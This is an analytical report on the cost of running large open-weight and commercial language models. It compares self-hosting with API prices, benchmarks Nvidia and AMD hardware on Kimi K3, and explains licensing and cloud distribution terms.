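At $38 an hour, the AMD server costs more than the API even at full load. The B300 server would break even with the API at about half load if it cost $38 an hour, and at about 70% load if it cost $56. These results depend on every request resembling the typical one. Requests with longer answers cost more through the API, which would favor the server. The AMD figures may also improve with better software, as they did for Kimi K2.5.

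SemiAnalysis calculates a much lower cost of $0.10 to $0.14 per million tokens on the B300 and $0.26 to $0.36 on AMD's MI355X. It assumes a busy server and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. DigitalOcean charges more than twice the price SemiAnalysis assumes for AMD's chips.

Running a model in-house is harder to justify on cost for work that can wait. The hosting company Doubleword halves its Kimi K3 prices when it has up to 24 hours to return a batch. At that price, the break-even, counting only output tokens, rises to about 3.7 billion tokens a month, or 1,400 a second. Overnight batches are also the work an organisation would most want for filling its server's idle hours.

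### How many requests make self-hosting cheaper

Patil's tests at different request rates also show when self-hosting becomes cheaper than a commercial service. The largest model in the study, Mixtral 8x7B, ran at 16-bit precision on two H100s that together cost $13.96 an hour. Each request again had 512 input and 256 output tokens. The cost of a million output tokens fell from $15.25 at one request a second to $3.16 at five, $1.67 at ten and $0.87 at 25, when the chips were at full capacity.

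Patil compared these costs with three commercial services, using only their prices for output tokens. Including input prices favors self-hosting in this test, contrary to what he expected, because the hourly rent already covers input while an API customer pays for it separately. With two input tokens for each output token, the effective price of Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $12 to $16 per million output tokens. The last column below assumes that the cost per token doubles when the request rate halves, which is nearly true at these low rates.

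| Commercial model | Output price per million | Break-even rate, output only | Price including input | Break-even rate, including input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12 | 1.5 to 2 requests/s | $16 | About 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $15 | About 1 | $21 | About 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | Below 1 | $40 | About 0.4 |

The two smaller models in the study each need only one H100 and break even below one request a second, even counting only output. This assumes that someone else pays for the second chip in the server. If the organisation pays for both chips, the models' costs double.

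One request a second is 86,400 a day, or about 86 from each employee of a 1,000-person company every day, including weekends. Customer service software and agents can reach that rate, but office workers who ask a few questions a day can't.

The comparison also makes self-hosting look better than it is, because Mixtral 8x7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the three commercial models. A buyer who is happy with a small open-weight model can pay another host to run it. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) calculated that one continuously rented chip would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month to break even against an API price of $0.60 per million tokens, and 14.9 billion against a price of $0.15. Both figures are well above what a single chip produced in the tests, so the token price alone couldn't justify renting one.

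### Payback on purchased hardware

Pan and colleagues found that organisations that buy hardware to run large models take far longer to recover the purchase price than those running small ones. Compared with paying for most commercial services, recovering the price of hardware for large models took years. The largest model they considered, Kimi-K2, needed 16 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which cost $240,000 in total. The table shows the number of months needed to recover the purchase price.

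| Open-weight model | Chips | Hardware | Tokens per second | Against GPT-5 | Against Claude 4 Sonnet | Against Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 200 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 A100 | $15,000 | 190 | 17.8 | 11.4 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2 A100 | $30,000 | 220 | 30.9 | 19.8 | 3.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6 A100 | $90,000 | 400 | 51.5 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
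| Kimi-K2 | 16 A100 | $240,000 | 800 | 69.3 | 44.0 | 8.7 |

Pan and colleagues assume full use for 160 hours a month, leave out staff, and count the price of the chips but not the servers around them. All three assumptions favor self-hosting. Kimi-K2 and Llama 3.3 70B also performed worse than GPT-5, scoring about 7 and about 28 points lower on average across four standard tests.

The assumed speeds favour the commercial services. Kimi-K2's 800 tokens a second is 50 per chip, while LMSYS got 22,300 tokens a second, or about 2,800 per chip, from an eight-chip server running a DeepSeek model. At ten times the assumed speed, the payback period would fall from 69 months to about seven, but only if the organisation needed about 5 billion tokens a month.

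The study suggests large models for organisations that process more than 50 million tokens a month, but by its own figures that threshold is far too low. Fifty million tokens cost about $350 at the GPT-5 prices it uses, so at that volume the Kimi-K2 hardware would take more than 50 years to pay for itself, even with free electricity. The study's 69-month payback period is based on about 507 million tokens a month, ten times as many. A $2,000 graphics card, however, would pay for itself in about six months at 50 million tokens a month.

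### Airbnb's customer service assistant

Airbnb's assistant answers customers in 11 languages with two open-weight Qwen models that run on the company's own servers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* that running it this way costs about $200,000 a year, compared with about $6 million through a commercial API. They describe both figures as internal estimates accurate only to an order of magnitude.

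The $200,000 covers power and the cost of the hardware spread over its working life. It leaves out engineers, on-call staff, model development and shared computing systems. The $6 million is based on the list price, with no negotiated discount, of an API that Zhao and colleagues don't name.

Their traffic figures allow a rough check. The assistant handles around 10 million customer messages a year. The larger model runs up to three times for each message, with about 8,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per run. That is at most about 246 billion tokens a year, so $6 million works out at about $24 per million tokens, even though nearly all the tokens are input. At Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3, the same tokens would cost about $800,000 before any caching discount.

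The actual bill could be several times higher, because 10 million is a rough figure and the calculation leaves out the smaller model that writes the replies. But the thirtyfold saving probably depends on comparison with an expensive commercial model. Staff costs could also change the result, since three engineers at an assumed $250,000 a year each would raise the cost of self-hosting to $950,000, still far below $6 million but above the Kimi K3 estimate.

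Airbnb is nevertheless a strong case for self-hosting. Its larger model is called about once a second on average, which is close to Patil's break-even rates, and its prompts are 16 times as long as his. The company also trained its models on its own support policies, which raised its score for correct answers from 0.825 to 0.93. Its engineers used a third fewer chips by changing how the serving software divided the work among them. With the same changes, 90% of the larger model's responses finished within 2.2 seconds, down from 3.9.

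### A programmer at Pegatron

Peng and colleagues at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, followed one programmer for eight weeks in 2026. He used Claude Opus through Anthropic's API for the first four weeks. He then switched to GLM-5.1 and later GLM-5.2, compressed to 4 bits, on four B200s that cost $16 an hour.

The API was much cheaper per token. Claude read 99.3% of its input from the cache, so a million tokens cost $0.57 on average. On the local chips, a million tokens cost $2.83 if the programmer paid for 160 hours of use and $11.87 if he paid for all 672 hours in the period. The API bill was still higher than the local bill for 160 hours, because the Claude setup processed 17 times as many tokens for a similar amount of code.

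| Cost over four weeks | Claude API | Local chips, shared | Local chips, dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, staff and space | none | $893 | $893 |
| Programmer's time on repairs | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

Local chips cost one programmer 40% less than the API when colleagues used them for the rest of the month, and 44% more when he had to pay for the whole month. The local setup stayed cheaper as long as he paid for fewer than about 405 of the 672 hours.

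The repair costs are based on how often the programmer had to fix his code. Fixes made up 46% of his saved changes with Claude and 75% with GLM. Peng and colleagues assume that each fix took 15 minutes of his time, at $35 an hour. If his time cost about $132 an hour, the extra repairs with GLM would cancel the saving from sharing. If each fix took half an hour, that would happen at $66 an hour.

The study covers only one programmer, who is also its first author and knew what he was testing. The coding software changed along with the model, and the study counts fixes by searching for words such as "fix" and "bug" in the descriptions of changes. It therefore shows that weaker output can reduce the savings, but not how much of the difference came from GLM itself.

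Peng and colleagues also simulated sending only the largest changes to Claude and the rest to GLM. Over all 613 changes in the study, this cost $8,412, compared with $11,419 for Claude alone and $7,388 for GLM alone. The share of fixes, 65%, was also between the two. *Create Your Own Work Stack* similarly recommends running simple tasks on small local models and harder ones on commercial services.

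### Reasons besides cost

Many organisations host their own models to control where their data goes. Sending source code to an outside company may require compliance audits under laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, and Peng and colleagues argue that keeping it on an internal network makes compliance much simpler. But a shared server creates a risk inside the company, because it holds text from several departments and may reuse cached text between requests. Pegatron limits this risk with separate network areas and access rules for each developer.

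A rented server keeps data away from the model's developer, but the data is still on a cloud company's machine. Dugan points out that many API providers don't store customers' prompts and suggests reading their terms before renting a server for privacy alone. An organisation whose rules forbid any outside processing has to use a server it owns or controls.

An organisation that has a model's weights can also keep using the same version for years, which helps when small changes in the model's behaviour can cause problems. Airbnb uses this control to test new versions under exactly the settings its customers will encounter.

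Holding the weights also lets an organisation retrain the model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, adapted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and news work. The model's average score on legal tests rose from 73.3 to 78.4 and its political neutrality score from 51.5 to 97.3, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for research and engineering that the company expects to reuse.

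Self-hosting can also give more predictable response times. Patil notes that commercial services don't promise how quickly an answer will begin, while an organisation with its own server can reserve enough capacity to meet a target. This leaves some of the capacity idle.

Running a model on its own server doesn't make an organisation fully independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Thomson Reuters still depends on the price and supply of chips and can't control the data Alibaba used to train the original model.

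## Serving trillion-parameter models from racks and clouds

Kimi K3's weights fill about two thirds of the memory in an eight-chip B300 server, leaving the rest for all the conversations it is handling. A cloud company can spread one copy of the model over dozens of chips, which lets it serve many more people at higher speed. This requires a very fast network between the chips and enough customers to keep all the chips busy.

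### How chips share one model

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculate in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that storing Kimi K3's weights alone at four bits each takes about six chips with 288 GB of memory apiece. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, can read a format that uses just over three bits per weight, which would cut the total to four chips. Hosts normally use more than the minimum to speed up answers and make room for more conversations.

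Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the model's layers, and each group passes its results to the next. Little data moves between groups, so an ordinary network is good enough, but each token still has to go through every group in turn, so users don't get faster answers. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips, which work at the same time and then add up their partial results. Each token takes less time, but the chips have to exchange data in every layer.

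Expert parallelism, which suits mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different chips. Kimi K3 has 896 experts, uses 16 of them for each token, and has 93 layers. If every layer has its own experts of equal size, each expert has about 33 million parameters, or 17 megabytes at four bits. During processing, a token is a list of a few thousand numbers that takes up perhaps 16 kilobytes, so sending the token to an expert moves about a thousandth as much data as fetching the expert would. The chip working on the token therefore sends it to the chips that hold the chosen experts, which do the arithmetic and return the results.

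The next layer can't start until those results arrive, and it routes tokens to its own experts, so the exchange repeats in every layer. With 896 experts scattered at random over 72 chips, a token's 16 experts sit on about 14 different chips. At 50 tokens a second, each token has 20 milliseconds to pass through 93 layers, or about 0.2 milliseconds per layer for the arithmetic and for sending data out and back. At 200 tokens a second, each layer has about 0.05 milliseconds. Speculative decoding relaxes these limits, but a slow network still uses up much of the time. Each layer also has to wait for the slowest chip.

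### Why one rack beats nine servers

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack connects 72 chips, each of which can send data to any other at about 900 GB per second. The B300 is nearly the same chip in an eight-chip server. It can send data to the other seven chips just as fast, but to a chip in another server at only about 100 GB per second.

The rack's first advantage is that it reads the weights faster. A server with many users needs almost every expert in every round of tokens. Eight chips that each read 8 terabytes a second take 24 milliseconds to get through Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights, so they can complete at most 41 rounds a second. A rack splits the reading among 72 chips and takes under 3 milliseconds. The eight-chip server can go faster only with speculative decoding or by serving so few people that each round uses a small share of the experts.

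The second advantage of a rack is that its chips can share one copy of the weights, which leaves more memory for conversations. Nine separate servers have the same 20.7 terabytes as a rack, but each needs its own copy. The nine copies take up 14 terabytes and leave less than 7 for conversations, while a single copy in a rack leaves 19. In practice, hosts keep several copies in a rack, so they gain less. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that some of the best GB300 set-ups for DeepSeek V4 Pro used groups of 32 chips to generate answers.

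Their measurements on single servers show how much memory matters. A B300 server, which has 50% more memory than a B200, handled 384 programming sessions at once, and 91% of the input it needed was already in the chips' own memory. The B200 handled 196 sessions with only 73% of the input there, and it fetched nearly 20% from the server's slower ordinary memory.

### Google's, Amazon's and AMD's systems

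Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin* that Google was connecting its TPUs at rack scale before Nvidia's first 72-chip rack. They also name Amazon's Trainium 3 UltraServer and AMD's Helios rack as competitors. Ibarra and colleagues write that messages between chips take several times as long to arrive in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks as in Google's and Amazon's systems. Nvidia has shortened the delay in Rubin.

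Google's groups of linked chips can be far larger than 72. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Google ran a training benchmark in November 2026 on 8,192 TPUs arranged in an 8 × 32 × 32 grid. AMD's largest entry had 128 chips. Its MI355X comes in eight-chip servers, and AMD can't offer a rack that works as one machine until Helios is available.

SemiAnalysis expected to test TPUs and AMD's rack-scale chips before the end of 2026, but its November cost table still listed only Nvidia's chips and AMD's MI355X. Google and Amazon have little reason to publish what a token costs them, so outsiders can only roughly compare their chips with Nvidia's.

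### What InferenceX measures

SemiAnalysis continuously reruns InferenceX, its public benchmark of AI hardware and serving software, on more than 1,000 chips. The benchmark's agent test, AgentX, replays 393 of the more than 8,000 coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded of its staff using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

SemiAnalysis replaced the text with filler to protect its staff's privacy, but kept the length of each request and the pattern of repetition between requests, so the server can reuse its cache about as often as it would in real work. The replay also keeps the pauses while a program runs, typically about 4 seconds, and the bursts of traffic when an agent starts helper agents, which happens in 44% of sessions. After loading the caches, SemiAnalysis measures for an hour. It repeats the test with more simultaneous sessions each time to plot total output against the speed each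 user gets.

SemiAnalysis converts speed into cost using its own estimate of what a hyperscaler pays to own and run each chip. A GB300 costs $2.31 an hour and processed 8,047 tokens a second in August, or 29 million an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.080. The next table gives the results for Kimi K3 at 50 tokens a second per user. The September figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*.

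| Hardware | Cost per chip-hour | Tokens/s per chip, August | Cost per million tokens, August | Late September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack | $2.31 | 8,047 | $0.080 | $0.038 |
| B300 server | $2.26 | 6,083 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| GB200 rack | $1.86 | 4,579 | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| B200, several linked servers | $1.73 | 3,976 | $0.12 | about $0.10 |
| AMD MI355X | $1.50 | 1,622 | $0.26 | $0.063 |

In about a month, AMD's cost fell by three quarters and the GB300 rack's by half, on the same hardware. According to Quilici and colleagues, AMD's software had broken down on long conversations when Kimi K3 came out, so it had a lot of room to improve. In August, an eight-chip AMD server cost more per token than Moonshot's API. At $38 an hour, it would now cost about $0.20 per million tokens at full load, less than half the API price for the same mix of tokens.

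The rack's lead over the server also grew, and it is largest when users want fast answers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* compares the two at three speeds.

| Speed for each user | B300 cost | Sessions at once | GB300 rack cost | Sessions at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 tokens/s | $0.14 | about 7 | $0.036 | about 171 |
| 119 tokens/s | $0.19 | about 4 | $0.058 | about 43 |
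| 161 tokens/s | $0.30 | about 1 | $0.065 | about 33 |

These results are consistent with the calculation based on reading weights, since the server can keep up only when it serves a handful of people. The host also needs about 171 sessions to reach the rack's lowest cost in this table, and a small organisation rarely has that many.

Using older, cheaper chips raises the cost of serving a model this large. An H200 costs its owner only $1.22 an hour, but SemiAnalysis measured $4.85 per million tokens for Kimi K3 on it, about 90 times the GB300's $0.054 in the same comparison. This is partly because neither Nvidia nor vLLM's developers have tuned their software to run Kimi K3 on the older generation.

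Racks aren't always cheaper, however. According to SemiAnalysis, linked B200 servers ran Kimi K3 at 149 tokens a second for $0.36 per million tokens, compared with $0.40 for a GB200 rack at the same speed. Quilici and colleagues also found that eight-chip servers cost less than racks for running MiniMax M3, which has about 430 billion parameters and fits easily on a few chips.

Nvidia's own results for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, also show little difference in throughput per chip between racks and a single server. In NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a table of benchmark results, four GB300 racks produced about 8,660 tokens a second per chip and one eight-chip B300 server produced about 8,790. The table doesn't give the speed for each user, and if the test allowed slow answers, as seems likely, it would have done little to reveal the rack's advantage.

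### From $0.08 to $15

Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, nearly 190 times the $0.08 that SemiAnalysis calculated for the GB300 rack in August. Most of the difference arises because the two figures cover different tokens.

The typical agent request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. At $0.08 per million tokens, it costs the host 1.14 cents. If 96% of the input comes from the cache, the customer pays 6.5 cents at Moonshot's prices: 4.1 cents for cached input, 1.7 for new input and 0.7 for output. The $15 output price applies to only 0.3% of the tokens. Averaged over all of them, the API charges $0.45 per million, less than six times the host's cost.

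The remaining gap comes from the chips' price and how busy they are. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The $5 rent is illustrative.

| Who pays | Cost of the request | Per million tokens of all kinds | Per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a GB300 rack, always full | 1.1 cents | $0.08 | $26 |
| Owner, half full on average | 2.3 cents | $0.16 | $51 |
| Host renting at $5 per chip-hour, half full | 4.9 cents | $0.35 | $111 |
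| Customer of Moonshot's API | 6.5 cents | $0.45 | $145 |

The last column divides the request's total cost by its 444 output tokens. On that basis, even the cheapest host spends more than $15 per million output tokens, which it can sustain because customers also pay for input. A host that rents its chips would have about a quarter of the price left for staff, failed hardware and profit. One that owns them would have nearly two thirds, but Moonshot also has to recover the cost of developing the model. Using September's $0.038 would halve the costs in the first three rows if the host has the newer software.

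The mix of cached input, new input and output tokens can change the average price per token by a factor of more than ten. A chat message with 2,000 new input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.35 cents, or $5.40 per million total tokens. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes the twentieth request of a session, with 234,900 cached tokens, 1,600 new input tokens and 390 output tokens, which would cost $0.34 per million at the same prices. A cost per million total tokens is therefore useful only when the mix is also given.

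MLPerf Endpoints, a separate benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, supports the conversion. It also tests Kimi K3 on agent tasks. NVIDIA (2026) reported that 48 GB300 chips produced 2,210 tokens a second in total and 56 per user. Forty-eight requests ran at once, so the total appears to count only output tokens. At $2.31 per chip-hour, that is about $14 per million output tokens, compared with $26 in August and $12 in September from SemiAnalysis' figures.

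### What faster answers cost

In SemiAnalysis' August results for Kimi K3, cost rises with speed when the model, workload and chip stay the same. The GB200 figures are from SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*.

| Speed for each user | B300: tokens/s per chip | B300: cost per million tokens | GB200 rack: cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens/s | 7,855 | $0.080 | $0.083 |
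| 50 tokens/s | 6,083 | $0.10 | $0.11 |
| 75 tokens/s | 4,650 | $0.14 | $0.16 |
| 100 tokens/s | 4,051 | $0.15 | $0.23 |
| 150 tokens/s | 2,075 | $0.30 | $0.41 |
| 200 tokens/s | 2,027 | $0.31 | No result |

Raising each user's speed from 30 to 200 tokens a second nearly quadruples the cost per token on the B300, because the chips process smaller batches. The cost rises unevenly because SemiAnalysis tested only 15 configurations, and one of them probably gave the results at both 150 and 200 tokens a second.

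An agent task with 100 typical requests costs the host about $1.10 at 30 tokens a second and $4.40 at 200. The faster setting cuts the wait for output by about 21 minutes, which is worth the extra $3.30 or so if a programmer is waiting for the result, but not if the job runs overnight.

### Vera Rubin

Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, began reaching cloud companies in 2026. Ibarra and colleagues estimated that its owner pays $3.57 per chip-hour, about 50% more than for a GB300. Published estimates of the benefit range from modest to enormous.

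| Test | Model | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, July | DeepSeek R1, short conversations | About 2 times the output of GB300 per megawatt up to 100 tokens/s per user, 4 times at 200 |
| Nvidia, August | Agents writing software | Up to 30 times the output per megawatt and a 35th of the token cost |
| SemiAnalysis, September | AgentX | 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the best GB300 set-up, but up to 67 times the output per dollar at 170 tokens/s |
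| MLPerf Endpoints, November | Kimi K3 | 11 times the output per kilowatt at 50 tokens/s |

The August figures come from Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026), and the September figures from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. Much of the range comes from the choice of speed. At the highest speeds, GB300 racks can serve very few users, so almost any rival looks many times better. The 39% figure compares Rubin with the highest-earning GB300 set-up, so it is the better guide for a host that can choose how fast to run.

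The MLPerf result is harder to explain that way, since both systems ran at about 50 tokens a second per user. Thirty-two Rubin chips served 1,024 requests at once and produced 41,414 tokens a second, or 1,294 per chip, against 46 per chip for the GB300. At the owners' prices, a million output tokens would cost about $0.77 on Rubin and $14 on GB300. The GB300 result is close to what SemiAnalysis measured in September, so Nvidia didn't pick an unusually weak baseline. Kimi K3 is the kind of model that should benefit most from Rubin, which reads its memory 2.8 times as fast as the GB300, but faster memory alone can't produce a 28-fold gain per chip. MLCommons had not finished reviewing the Rubin result when Nvidia published it. One request in ten waited more than 4.7 seconds for an answer to begin on Rubin, compared with 2.3 seconds on the GB300.

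### The cost of a rack

Multiplying SemiAnalysis' chip-hour costs by 72 gives the cost of each rack to a very large owner.

| Rack | Per hour | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $134 | $1.2 million |
| GB300 | $166 | $1.5 million |
| Vera Rubin | $257 | $2.3 million |

At August's speed, a GB300 rack handled about four typical agent requests a second. An agent that receives 50 tokens a second takes about 9 seconds to get its 444 tokens, then spends about 4 seconds running a program, so it sends a request about every 13 seconds. The rack could therefore keep about 50 agents working, at a little over $3 an hour each.

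An eight-chip B300 server costs its owner $18 an hour and can serve about four busy agents at the same speed. Ten agents would need three servers, at $54 an hour, and buying a rack for them would make no sense. The rack becomes cheaper at about 40 busy agents. Better software lets a rack serve more agents but doesn't lower this threshold much, because the rack costs about as much as nine servers however few agents use it.

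### The cost of a gigawatt

A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion to build, including the chips, and about $0.9 billion a year to run. If each GB300 chip needs 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server, network and cooling, a gigawatt can power 400,000 chips in about 5,600 racks. Hardwareluxx reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has more, with 440,000 GB300 and 110,000 GB200 chips.

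Spreading the $38 billion over five years gives $7.6 billion a year, and running costs bring the total to $8.5 billion. Dividing by 400,000 chips and 8,760 hours gives $2.43 per chip-hour, within about 5% of SemiAnalysis' estimate for the GB300. The agreement is partly luck, because leaving out interest understates the cost, while writing off the building as quickly as the chips overstates it. Interest at 8% on an average balance of $19 billion would add about $1.5 billion a year. If the chips and building lasted only three years, the cost would rise to $3.87 per chip-hour.

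At August's speed, those chips would handle about 22,600 typical agent requests a second, or almost 2 billion a day, enough for nearly 300,000 agents working around the clock. A token costs about the same as in a single full rack, because a gigawatt site is thousands of racks doing the same job in parallel.

### Which savings come from scale

A large host can keep its machines busier because it pools many people's demand. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress varies around its average by about the square root of that average. To have enough capacity at nearly every moment, a host might plan for the average plus three times that variation.

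| Average requests in progress | Capacity needed | Average load |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 51% |
| 100 | 130 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 1,095 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10,300 | 97% |

A host gets most of this saving by about a thousand requests, which need a few dozen racks at most. Agent traffic is burstier than the calculation assumes because one session can start several helpers at once, so a real host needs somewhat more spare capacity.

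Pooling users within one country doesn't remove the daily cycle, since they mostly work and sleep at the same hours. A host with customers on several continents has a steadier load, and it can sell its quiet hours at a discount for work that can wait. A server used only 40 hours a week has an average load of at most 24%. Raising that to 60% cuts the cost per token by 60%. Going from 60% to 80% saves another 25%, and further increases save little.

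An operator with a big fleet can also shift chips between jobs, which someone with one server cannot do. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes how Z.ai and Xiaomi offer a premium fast service on some of the chips they already had, instead of buying special hardware. The software can reassign chips from hour to hour as demand changes.

SemiAnalysis puts a B300 at $2.26 an hour for a hyperscaler, $2.52 from a neocloud and $3.00 at retail, so the largest buyers pay about 25% less than the smallest. Google and Amazon can save more by designing their own chips, which avoids Nvidia's profit margin but adds design costs. Running costs, including electricity, make up about 11% of the yearly cost of the gigawatt site, so cutting the power price by a third would save less than 4%.

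Software engineering can cut hosting costs the most. SemiAnalysis measured DeepSeek R1 on the same B300 chips with different software. Each chip produced about 1,000 tokens a second with the basic set-up, 8,000 after spreading the experts over many chips and separating prompt processing from generation, and 14,000 after adding speculative decoding. This work costs about the same for a fleet of any size. A 10% improvement is worth about $146,000 a year to the owner of one GB300 rack, which wouldn't pay for one engineer in many places, and $850 million a year to the owner of a gigawatt of capacity.

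Small hosts get much of this engineering for free, but later. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes that developers made to open-source serving programs while using the group's benchmark as a target. The engineering also gets harder as systems grow. In a large system, the program that sends each session back to the machine holding its cache can become the bottleneck. One fix to Nvidia's version of this program raised output by 22% with 512 sessions running.

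The next table combines the savings for Kimi K3 on agents' work and shows where they level off. It uses August's speeds and assumes the loads and rack prices in the middle rows.

| Host | Cost per chip-hour | Average load | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B300 server, office hours only | $3.00 | 24% | $0.57 |
| One GB300 rack | $3.00 | 50% | $0.21 |
| 100 GB300 racks | $2.60 | 70% | $0.13 |
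| One gigawatt of GB300 racks | $2.31 | 75% | $0.11 |

Moving from a lightly used server to a half-full rack cuts costs by more than 60%, and growing to 100 racks cuts the remaining cost by almost 40%. Growing another fiftyfold saves only about 17%, mostly from cheaper chips. A company with 100 well-run racks, which cost about $14 million a month at these prices, can therefore sell access to an open-weight model at close to a hyperscaler's cost if its software is equally good. With GB300 costs halving in a month, a host that falls a few weeks behind on software can lose more than it would gain by growing fiftyfold.

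## Who may host which models, and how much capacity exists

A company with 100 well-run racks can serve a large model at close to a hyperscaler's cost per token, but only if it has the right to run the model. Developers of closed models give that right to very few companies. For an open-weight model, the right depends on the licence, and some of the largest models released in 2026 have licences that restrict commercial hosts.

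### Closed models and the clouds that sell them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through their own apps and APIs and through cloud companies, without giving customers the weights. For example, a business that already keeps its data with Amazon can use Claude through its Amazon account and pay for the tokens on the same bill.

The company that pays for the chips varies. Google owns the model, the chips and the cloud, so it pays for the chips itself when it sells Gemini on Google Cloud. Anthropic pays for the computing when a cloud company runs Claude for its own customers, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip users, while Microsoft pays when it runs OpenAI's models.

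Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure, until the two companies ended that arrangement on April 27, 2026. The table combines the terms OpenAI (2026) announced with details from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

| | Before | Since April 27, 2026 |
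|---|---|---|
| Clouds that may sell OpenAI's products | Microsoft's, with few exceptions | Any that OpenAI chooses, though new products normally reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to the models | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft pays OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI products | Nothing |
| OpenAI pays Microsoft | 20% of revenue | 20% through 2030, up to a total cap |

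Suppose a customer spends $100 on an OpenAI model. If the customer buys through Azure, Microsoft now keeps the whole $100 and pays for the computing. If the customer buys directly from OpenAI, the company gives Microsoft $20, until its payments reach the cap, and pays for the computing out of the other $80. OpenAI earns nothing directly from a sale on Azure, so it has a strong reason to sell through its own service or other clouds.

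The old agreement also let OpenAI's payments end if the company achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. The new one removes that condition (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

Amazon is the main new seller. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. OpenAI could spend much of Amazon's investment on Amazon's computing.

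### What open-weight licences allow

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 allows anyone to download, run, modify and sell copies of the model, but adds conditions for larger businesses. The licence text on Hugging Face defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to the model, for example by selling API access, in a way that lets them control its inputs, its parameters or the data used to retrain it. A company that runs such a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of Kimi K3 if the company and its affiliates together have had more than $20 million in revenue from all sources in any 12 months.

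Products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must also display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to a company's internal use, or to use through Moonshot or a host it has certified.

| Use of Kimi K3 | Agreement with Moonshot? | Display the name? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank runs it on its own server for its staff | No | No |
| A start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue sells API access | No | No |
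| A cloud company with $1 billion in yearly revenue sells API access | Yes | Only if the product is large enough |
| A retailer builds it into a shopping app that earns $30 million a month | No | Yes |

Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is already above it. A new host with no other business could run about five GB300 racks before it had to negotiate, since a half-full rack would earn about $4 million a year at the speeds SemiAnalysis measured in August and Moonshot's prices for agents' work.

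The agreement can be expensive. Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter, cites a Reuters report that Moonshot is asking some hosts for up to 30% of their revenue. A typical agent request costs the customer 6.5 cents at Moonshot's prices, so a 30% share is about 2 cents. A host that rents chips at $5 an hour and runs them at half capacity spends about 4.9 cents on computing for the request, so it would lose money after paying that share. A host that owns its chips spends about 2.3 cents and would still profit. The revenue share therefore favors hosts with cheap chips and busy machines, which are mostly the large ones.

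Moonshot kept both conditions for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Meta set the same revenue threshold for Muse Spark Open, which it released in October 2026 and calls the most capable open-weight model from the United States. DeepSeek's licences set no limit.

| Model | Total and active parameters | Selling access to the model |
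|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | Agreement needed above $20 million in yearly revenue |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion, 42 billion | Agreement needed above $20 million in yearly revenue |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | No revenue limit |

Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* is the source for Meta's parameter counts and both companies' licence terms. It describes the licences of DeepSeek's models in general as permissive, like the widely used MIT licence. The parameter counts for V4 Pro come from SemiAnalysis. Meta also lets developers use its model to train smaller ones.

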